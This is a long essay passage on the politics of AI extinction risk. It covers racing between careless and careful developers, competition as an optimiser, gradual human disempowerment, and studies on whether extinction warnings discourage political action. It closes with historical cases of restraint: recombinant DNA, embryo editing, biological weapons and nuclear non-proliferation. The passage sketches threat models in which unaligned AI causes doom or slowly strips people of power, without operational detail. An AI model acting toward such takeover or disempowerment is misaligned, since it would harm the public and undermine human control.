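AI builders may misjudge the risk. Grace allows that people could make a deadly machine by mistake, and this worried Yudkowsky most in 2006. Hardly anyone would press a button knowing that it would cause a global catastrophe, but people can be confidently wrong about what it does. Yudkowsky tells a story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It classified 100 new photographs perfectly, then did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

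The danger grows with the number of builders, since a single overconfident one can endanger everybody. If each builder has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that a deadly system is safe, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two builders and 65% with ten. So good information alone will not make every builder hold back voluntarily. This makes politics more important, because a law can bind a company that is sure its own system is harmless.

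Delay may also favour reckless builders. Grace attributes to Alexander the worry that a campaign for caution would mostly slow careful American companies, letting others build advanced AI first. Suppose nine careful projects each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster and a tenth, reckless project has a 5% chance. If all ten run for a decade, the chance of avoiding disaster is 55%. Stopping the nine careful projects raises it only to 60%, while stopping the reckless one raises it to 91%. If the careful projects were also doing the most useful safety research, stopping them could increase the risk.

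This is a strong objection to voluntary pauses but a weaker one to laws that cover everybody. Grace adds that the "we" in "we would lose" usually means the United States or people worried about AI safety, but that others could act too. If the United States would accept limits but fears that China would race ahead, China could propose a joint slowdown and expect the United States to agree.

Racing against a careless rival can be a mistake even for a player who would use the power better. In one of Grace's models, an unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival invests nothing in safety and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Half the value of the careful player's safety work carries over to the rival's system. The careful player does best by putting everything into safety, even though this removes any chance of winning.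 This result depends heavily on the rival using the research. Different assumptions reverse the answer, and Grace says that the models probably aren't very good.

The hardest problem for a lasting pause is that computing power accumulates. Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that better hardware lets people build an AI with less understanding of intelligence, without making Friendliness any easier. He called this Moore's law of mad science, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Chips would also keep improving during a pause on training, so developers might advance very quickly when it ended, with less time to notice mistakes.

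In the earlier example, two projects running for ten years have an 82% chance of avoiding disaster. If the number of projects doubles every two years as hardware gets cheaper, from two in the first two years to 32 in the last two, the chance falls to 29%. A limit on today's leading companies would lose its effect unless governments also controlled the supply of advanced chips, and better algorithms could weaken even those controls. Grace includes restrictions on the production and trade of computing hardware among the possible ways to slow AI down. Yudkowsky's 2022 condition for removing the time limit was far stricter, a worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. That is close to a unanimous plan, and he is probably right that no one could keep it up indefinitely. But a weaker agreement might be enough to gain ten or twenty years for alignment research.

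### Competition as the optimiser

Some writers also see competition as a kind of optimiser, a process that steers society towards results that nobody in it wants. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander imagines a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each also produces waste that costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. If every farmer does the same, they all earn nothing again.

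No farmer wants a polluted lake, but competition rewards farmers who pollute it. By Yudkowsky's broad definition, this competition is an optimisation process, though a loose one, since markets don't rank outcomes very consistently. In AI, a company that spends an extra year on safety may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Such competition could lead to disaster even if no AI were an unbounded optimiser.

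*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen without a sudden takeover, through steps that may each look sensible to whoever takes them. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, competition gives companies and governments less reason to care what people want, and people have less power to object.

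Butterick reaches a related conclusion about democracy, that AI can have political effects without intending them, just as the Colorado River carved the Grand Canyon. Employers have an incentive to replace staff with AI before their competitors do. But a firm that automates its work makes that work easy to copy, so even its owners may lose in the end. He expects people without jobs to depend on AI companies for basic needs, which would make those companies very hard to oppose. The government would depend on them too, because it would collect less in income and payroll taxes, which provided 84% of US federal revenue in 2023.

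Much of this is speculative. It assumes that AI will replace labour on an enormous scale, and Butterick himself describes AI's results so far as middling. He also represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies. His best comparison is with oil states, where governments funded by oil need taxpayers less and so have less reason to listen to them. But most of his examples were never secure democracies. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that institutions can make a great difference if they are strong before the money arrives.

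If competition is the optimiser, a technical solution to alignment is not enough. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants would help the owner compete, so it would help the fish farmer run an unfiltered farm. The farmers need a rule, such as a fine of more than $300 a month for switching off a filter. Polluting then no longer pays, and every farmer is better off than without the rule. Governments routinely solve problems like this, so on this version of the argument politics is the main solution.

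Enforcing rules is harder when the rule-makers are also competing. No world government can fine a country that races ahead with AI, and companies that profit from the race can use some of their profits to influence legislation. Alexander concluded in 2014 that only something stronger than competition could end it, and hoped for a superintelligence with human values, which leads back to Yudkowsky's difficult local plan. But the lake example shows only that people need someone able to enforce an agreement. Countries can sometimes enforce agreements on one another through inspections and trade sanctions, though much less reliably than a court can with fish farmers.

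Butterick also thinks the time for political action is limited. He draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that people have the most freedom to choose before they have invested heavily in a technology and built habits around it. Workers who can strike and taxpayers whom the state needs have leverage they might lose later. Butterick thinks AI companies still need the public more than the public needs them, and urges readers to use their votes while this remains true.

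Accelerationists draw the opposite lesson. The philosopher Nick Land has described capitalism and technology as a single process that is escaping human control, and he welcomes it. Since 2022 a looser online movement, effective accelerationism, has urged people to build AI faster. Even if nobody can stop the process, that doesn't make it good, so accelerationists need a separate argument for welcoming it. Those who campaign against AI regulation also can't easily claim that regulation doesn't work, because they would then have little reason to oppose it. They can reply that regulation would only delay the inevitable and deny people the benefits in the meantime, but then it could also delay the dangers.

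## Whether the picture discourages political action

Governments seldom restrict a profitable technology unless enough people want them to, and several critics think that describing AI as an unstoppable optimiser weakens that demand. Their objections differ, however, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to another.

### An inevitable machine

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan complains of "the manufacture of inevitability". Technology executives announce that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every kind of thinking, is coming whether anyone likes it or not. When they say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He argues that the prediction starts to come true because people act on it: investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers go where the funding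 is, and governments hold back from regulation so as not to handicap their own companies.

He thinks the public learns helplessness from this and comes to believe that only visionary engineers can shape the future. The story also hides decisions that particular people made. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Employees threatened to leave, and he soon had his job back. Investors and staff decided the outcome, not any law of technology.

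In autumn 2026 the science writer Philip Ball made a similar complaint in Prospect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Ball thought the media had accepted his warning far too readily. In Ball's view, the industry has persuaded people that its products are beyond their understanding and that technical advance is practically "an inevitable law of nature".

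These complaints confuse the machine with its builders. The growth claim is only about the finished system, and anyone who campaigns for a ban must believe that people can still choose not to finish it. Coxon did not hide the companies' part in this, since he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. O'Sullivan's best examples come from executives who want to build AGI without interference. O'Sullivan's own proposals include international limits on the most dangerous research and a duty on developers to demonstrate safety before release, which many people who fear extinction also want.

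### Crowding out other questions

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how people reason about them. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that once people assume AGI will arrive, every other policy has to fit around that assumption. In their view, people then stop asking what kinds of AI they want, who should develop it and within what limits, and ask only how to align the superintelligence that is supposedly coming.

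The paper also criticises calculations that multiply a small reduction in extinction risk by the number of people who could live in the future. If that number is 10^15, reducing the risk by one in a million would save a billion lives on average, more than any hospital or labour law could. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgements, which nobody can check against repeated trials, and that the method neglects dignity and rights because they are hard to multiply. This criticism is fair to make of anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but it has less force against people who put the risk at 10% or more, because a 10% chance of killing everyone alive today would be urgent even if future generations counted for nothing.

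Their most useful suggestion is that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer coordinate against existential threats. They say this needs empirical research. If the suggestion is correct, people who fear extinction have a strong reason to care about ordinary governance.

AlgorithmWatch complains that existential risk gets too much political attention. Müller and Spielkamp describe how Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed a fellow with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. A funder that thought politics was futile would have had no reason to do this. The fear of superintelligence may have sent people into the wrong political fights, as AlgorithmWatch believes, but that is different from keeping them out of politics.

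### A problem to solve for good

*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's first essay on existential risk, from 2002, which defines the term so strictly that neither a genocide nor a world war qualifies. Drawing on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, the chapter argues that people will always be a danger to one another, and that the only protection is to build durable public institutions and shared public goods. Any attempt to end this danger for good would need a fixed and controllable idea of what a human being is, and so would in effect abolish politics. The chapter traces the logic of genocide to such attempts.

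This criticism does apply to some plans that pessimists have favoured. In Yudkowsky's local plan, the first well-designed AI protects everybody from all later ones, and Alexander once hoped for a superintelligence strong enough to end destructive competition. If such a plan worked, people might never need to negotiate about AI again, but they might also be unable to. But the comparison with genocide goes too far. Doctors and governments eradicated smallpox for good without redefining humanity or abolishing politics. Arendt's objection applies much more to an AI with the power to enforce safety everywhere than to a vaccine, because the AI would govern people. It applies poorly to a treaty on AI, which would need inspectors, renewals and continual argument. *Endgame Philosophy* itself notes that many researchers in the field have focused their advocacy on global governance and scientific collaboration.

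The chapter also warns that if humanity has only one chance to avoid a catastrophe, officials can defend mass surveillance or detention as the only way to catch dangerous people in time. An article in New Humanist develops this concern into nearly the opposite of the claim that the picture discourages political action. It warns that democracies frightened of superintelligence may resort to emergency powers, and that fear "can harden law into tyranny". Good laws, it argues, are open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. The article praises much of the EU's AI Act but says it should have a clause that makes its rules expire unless legislators renew them. It also points out that neither Parliament nor Congress passed an act to create the British and American AI safety institutes.

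Public helplessness and government overreaction could occur together, since people who feel powerless are unlikely to resist an emergency law. But a government that overreacts is hardly treating politics as futile. The examples in New Humanist are also mild. The institutes could only make recommendations when the article appeared, and laws without expiry dates are normal in most democracies. The danger is real if fear keeps growing, but these examples don't show that it has arrived.

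### What the manifestos and papers contain

Critics often call the existential-risk literature fatalistic, a claim readers can check against the texts. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared how three manifestos describe the future, the social order, the role of science, and people's ability to change the outcome. They chose *The Problem* (2025), by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent people who fear extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represented accelerationists. The 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented scholars who concentrate on present harms.

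They found determinism in all three accounts. Unless people take or avoid some particular course of action, MIRI expects AI to wipe out humanity, Andreessen expects markets and technology to bring abundance, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic", but also report that MIRI sees a narrow window for action and wants governments to create a global "off switch" for superintelligence development.

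This stretches the word "fatalistic" too far. A doctor may be a fatalist if he says that an operation would be pointless, but not if he says that the patient will die without it. Likewise, MIRI accepts the growth claim in its manifesto but rejects the futility claim. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a better point when they criticise MIRI for offering only one remedy. A reader who believes that only a worldwide halt will work, and that governments will never agree to one, could easily decide that there is nothing left to try, although the manifesto doesn't draw that conclusion.

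Oldenburg and Papyshev's method also has limits. One text cannot represent a whole camp, and they say their analysis is only a snapshot. They also find deterministic thinking in the AI policies of the European Union and five countries, including a 2023 US order that placed duties on developers whose models needed more than 10^26 calculations to train. If even a rule that constrains developers counts as deterministic, the label is not much help in identifying writing that discourages political action. They say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers and leave that question to later research.

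Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) covered many more texts. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 records. They removed duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject only briefly, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one. They found bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, and one predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

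This is better evidence than a single manifesto would be that the literature neglects the people and firms behind AI. But Bareis and colleagues deliberately covered only peer-reviewed work, not the books, blogs and manifestos through which most people meet the argument. Leaving politics out also doesn't imply that it is useless, just as an engineering paper on why bridges collapse can omit the transport ministry without implying that the ministry is powerless. Bareis and colleagues even complain that talk of extinction has too much influence on policy, citing a Californian bill that would have made companies liable for catastrophes. The movement that warns of extinction helped to draft that bill, so it had not given up on politics.

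Researchers can establish how texts affect readers only by testing people, not by reading the texts. A gloomy essay might make one reader give up and make another angry enough to join a protest. A hopeful one might persuade both that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

### Distraction from present harms

The largest tests measure whether fear of future AI distracts people from the harm AI does now. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with today's risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess risks in public, quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both.

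Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as a series of premises. According to the argument, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they recommend regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer discussion towards future risks.
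- It leads politicians to concentrate on future systems when they legislate.

A further premise is that these effects distract people from real harms today.

Swoboda and colleagues think that the evidence for each step is weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear does. Executives have long dominated debates about their own industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played the dangers down. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Attention to present harms does not always come at the expense of future ones, since a rule that addresses a present harm may also make a later catastrophe less likely. They accept some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do little to prevent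 extinction.

The seven researchers reasonably conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but this doesn't show that it is false. Politicians have passed a few laws about deepfakes, but they might have passed more if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The institute has an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

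*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) compares people who have read the warnings with people who have not. Its three experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants from an online panel: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to make them more alike.

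The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Relative to the control group, those ratings changed as follows.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
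|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. In the table, only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses that threshold. The fall did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. So the headlines might have distracted people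 slightly, but a large effect is unlikely.

The participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. It therefore seems unlikely that fear of superintelligence had displaced all of people's other concerns by 2024. But seeing five headlines once is very different from reading about extinction for years, and the experiments measured only participants' immediate views.

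*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results are also about individuals. The results count against a simple theory of distraction but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two issues at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both. AlgorithmWatch's complaint is mostly about institutions, so Hoes and Gilardi have not refuted it.

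The researchers also did not report a test of discouragement. Their earlier experiments asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign one, and the second experiment also asked about support for AI governance. These questions are much closer to political action than ratings of harm, but the published article does not report the results. Others could check them, because the researchers have deposited their data. But a test of fatalism would need headlines saying that nothing could be done, and the ones used said that AI was dangerous.

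### Fear and the belief that something can be done

A person may be very worried about AI and still do nothing about it. Suppose people weigh how much is at stake against the effort of acting. Their motive to act is then roughly

motive = stakes × perceived chance of making a difference.

On a simple account, a person's motive for political action is the stakes multiplied by the perceived chance that acting will help. If a warning makes someone rate the stakes at 100 instead of 10 but halves that chance from 2% to 1%, the motive rises from 0.2 to 1. It falls only if the perceived chance drops below 0.2%. On this account, a frightening message can increase political action if it leaves people a little hope, but will end it if it leaves them none.

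In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model in which people who feel threatened ask whether they can do anything about it. Those who think they can will try to deal with the danger, while those who think they can't will try to manage their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. For the second group, more fear could mean less action, which is what the discouragement claim predicts.

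Frightening messages have worked better in experiments than this model might suggest. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles, with about 27,000 participants, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). On average, frightening messages changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. They had more effect if they also told people what to do, but the researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Many of these studies were about health, though, and a person can go for a test or stop smoking without anyone else's cooperation, whereas very few people can halt the training of an AI model by themselves.

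Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can stop it alone. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave people articles about global warming that ended either with dire consequences or with possible solutions. Among people who strongly believed that the world is just, the dire ending increased doubt that global warming was real. A much larger 2024 study by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven approaches on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information about climate change the most. But none of the approaches made people put more effort into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees, and several made them do less.

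Fear may encourage easy actions, such as posting a message, without encouraging harder ones. This matters for AI because signing an open letter takes a minute, while changing a law may take years. But the tree-planting result doesn't show that fear reduces political action, since completing a tedious task to have trees planted is a private act and a poor proxy for joining a campaign.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages about AI with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low despite well-publicised warnings in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that it linked to AI.

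Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The first may be weaker than it sounds, because a group of laboratories repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death and did not find the original effect. The other two are plausible. For example, a parent can easily imagine a teenager becoming attached to a chatbot, but has probably never imagined a machine that redesigns itself.

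The researchers work for campaigning organisations and want to promote a particular strategy, but they take the risk of extinction seriously themselves, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate how badly the message performs. The more important limitation is that the ranking only compares messages with each other. If a message about jobs persuades 30 people in 100 to act and a message about extinction persuades ten, the second is a poor choice for a campaign, but it may still be better than silence. None of the three reasons the researchers give is that people consider politics futile. The public may be unmoved by superintelligence because it seems unreal rather than unstoppable.

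Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which they count among the films that raised public concern and mobilised people. Nuclear war is an extinction threat too. They answer that people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that millions could remember the bombing of their own cities. If they are right, warnings of extinction by AI may become more effective as people see more AI systems get out of control. The warnings would then be weak partly because people lack familiar examples, and that could change quickly.

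### Who might be discouraged

The evidence that the picture discourages political action is strongest for people who accepted Yudkowsky's argument early. Grace complains that they dismissed the option of not building a dangerous machine. This is one insider's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what Yudkowsky recommended in 2006. They might have put more effort into politics if they had thought it more likely to work.

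Yet MIRI now calls for an international halt, while keeping the growth claim and much the same picture of AI. This suggests that people are discouraged mainly by the belief that nobody can stop AI developers, which they can drop without becoming less afraid of AI.

The evidence that this picture discourages the wider public from political action is weak. New Humanist reports YouGov polling in which the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. In 2024, 39% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Very few people had protested, though, while nuclear weapons and climate change had both led to mass demonstrations. Fatalism could explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. New Humanist suggests that people are reluctant to oppose a technology that might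 cure a relative's cancer. Trippenbach and colleagues found that AI came low on the public's list of important problems, so people may rarely think about the danger rather than despair of preventing it.

The reaction to Coxon's resignation in 2026 also counts against a general claim that extinction warnings make people passive. Ball thought the warning was overblown, but he described a frenzied debate and "political scrambling" in response. One episode is not enough to establish how long such interest lasts, or whether it reaches people who don't follow the news closely.

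A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give everyone the same account of a dangerous AI, then tell some people that companies will build it whatever anyone does, and tell others which governments and companies could prevent it. The two groups would have to differ only in whether they learned that anything could be done. Researchers could then ask both groups to write to a politician or volunteer an hour for a campaign. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a related design, in which AI experts each read one of four passages chosen at random. The passages included a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. But they differed in author, subject and vividness, so the design could not isolate the effect of fatalism.

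If the group told that AI was inevitable took less political action, this would support the discouragement claim but would not make the growth claim less likely. Someone who believes that a superintelligent AI would be impossible to stop once built should not hide this to avoid discouraging people. But they can avoid adding that its construction is impossible to stop, unless they also have evidence for that. The obvious place to look for such evidence is the history of other dangerous technologies.

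## Whether dangerous technologies have been restrained before

Grace thinks history contradicts the claim that if a technology is possible and valuable, somebody will build it. People who think nobody can stop AI often rely on this claim. Grace lists valuable technologies that people seem to have held back over safety or ethics, including recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria.

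Grace offers these as guesses, and some are better than others. She says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. But an American regulator has no authority over trials in other countries, so the ban can't fully explain why nobody developed a vaccine. Valuable technologies can also progress slowly when nobody is holding them back, so slow progress isn't enough to prove restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace reasonably takes this delay as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people suppose.

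AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test, counting only cases where someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would fall mainly on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three such cases. Geoengineering to limit global warming might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have produced Covid vaccines more than a month sooner.

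The biggest doubt about these cases, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is who would have collected the gains. A cooler planet benefits people who paid nothing towards it, so no company stood to make a trillion dollars by cooling it. The cases are good evidence that rules and social norms can restrain technologies that would benefit the public, but weaker evidence that they can restrain a product that makes its owner rich.

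### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. Berg had already postponed his own experiment of the second kind in 1971, after a colleague pointed out that it would put tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

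The pause lasted just over seven months. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume work under safeguards. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that only four or five voted against the final statement. The next day, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The restrictions stayed largely intact until the end of 1978.

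Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium. It helped that the field was small and many of its members depended on the same funder. The worst fear was that a single careless laboratory would release a new disease, but hundreds of millions of later experiments have caused no documented harm to public health.

Lack of demand does not explain the pause, because scientists badly wanted to do this research and commercial demand was growing. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter.

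The rules came under more strain when laboratories began racing to clone the gene for insulin. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat gene using a plasmid, a ring of bacterial DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, his colleagues kept working with the clones, though they eventually destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. The company Genentech found a legal way round the rules. Cloning the natural human gene required a maximum-security laboratory, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial gene, and its bacteria were producing insulin by September 1978.

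Yi thinks the rules were relaxed partly because of commercial interests. But biologists had also learned that the laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous, and that bacteria lack the machinery to use most natural genes from higher organisms. A pause meant to give people time to assess a danger should end when they find the danger is small.

### Editing human embryos

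*Trust in Science* points out that scientists handled CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing DNA, much as they had handled recombinant DNA. Informal discussions led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a larger conference. The most controversial use was editing embryos that would become children, because those children would pass the changes on to their descendants.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody stopped him beforehand, although he had told several scientists abroad about his plans. The public found out after the births, when a journalist discovered documents about the clinical trial and He announced the result himself. A scientist who did not want credit might have stayed hidden for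 much longer. Restraint in embryo editing depends on a large and scattered group, since many fertility clinics could attempt the same if they hired someone with the right skills.

One person who breaks the norm against editing embryos can harm a few children and their descendants, but not society as a whole, so the norm can survive an occasional breach. Grace considers it a notable example of restraint because countries hold back without any explicit agreement, even though editing would make them more competitive. But that advantage is mostly hypothetical. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genes, and nobody knows how to edit them all safely. Lack of demand explains much of the restraint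 so far, so the case will be a better test if editing becomes useful.

### A treaty without inspectors

At the end of the Asilomar conference, a spokesman for the Soviet delegates said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the Soviet government had already decided to use genetic engineering to make more effective germs for warfare. This doesn't prove that Soviet scientists broke the moratorium, but Berg could have known only whether researchers who worked in the open had observed it.

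The secret Soviet programme also violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that Britain's draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, before states signed the treaty in 1972 and it took effect in March 1975. The programme grew to 40–50 facilities and an island test site, and its factories could start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

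Signs of cheating on the treaty appeared early. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how a Russian magazine reported the leak that November, after which the authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Western governments learned much more in October 1989, over 14 years after the treaty came into force, when the director of a major weapons laboratory defected to Britain.

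Exposure did not end the programme. Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had. Talks about access to Russia's military laboratories then continued until 1996 and failed. Three of them were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

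Inspections might also have helped the side that kept its word. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 but had no easy way to prove it without inspections. Its agencies also kept feeding the Soviet Union false hints of a secret American programme until 1971. The Federation of American Scientists' summary *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that these hints may have reinforced Soviet suspicions that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg, however, concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the hints had not affected the Soviet decision.

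The Biological Weapons Convention looks better when judged by attacks. It has 188 members, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) finds no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the 50 years since the treaty took effect. Part of the reason is probably that states had little use for biological weapons, which are slow and unpredictable, and countries with nuclear weapons had a more reliable deterrent. Soviet leaders clearly did want biological weapons, but they would still have had to decide to use them, knowing that the other side might retaliate. If the growth claim is true, an AI developer could cause a catastrophe without deciding to attack anyone, so fear of retaliation would be a much weaker safeguard.

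### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of restraint despite strong demand. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and nine countries have them today. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began work on a bomb and stopped. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Lack of interest can't explain these cases, though governments did change how much other countries wanted a bomb. The United States, for example, promised to defend its allies and could threaten to withdraw its protection if they built their own bombs.

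The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, cheated and left. Each of these countries can destroy cities, but so far others have been able to deter them. If preventing the end of the world had required every country to comply, the treaty would have failed long ago.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and measures the material there. In 1992 its measurements showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium could not be right. In Iraq, inspectors visited the sites the government had declared but did not discover its secret weapons programme, which came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained stronger powers to look for undeclared work.

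Efforts to keep nuclear designs secret were not very successful. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a country also needs a large industrial effort to make the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and Libya never got close to building one. Restraint worked mainly because these materials were scarce and hard to make.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was much better at stopping new countries from getting nuclear weapons than at restraining those that already had them. It let five countries keep their weapons, and the world's stockpile grew from roughly 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. An AI agreement with the same weakness would keep out new developers but let the leading companies, which are closest to building a dangerous system, continue.

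### What the record leaves out

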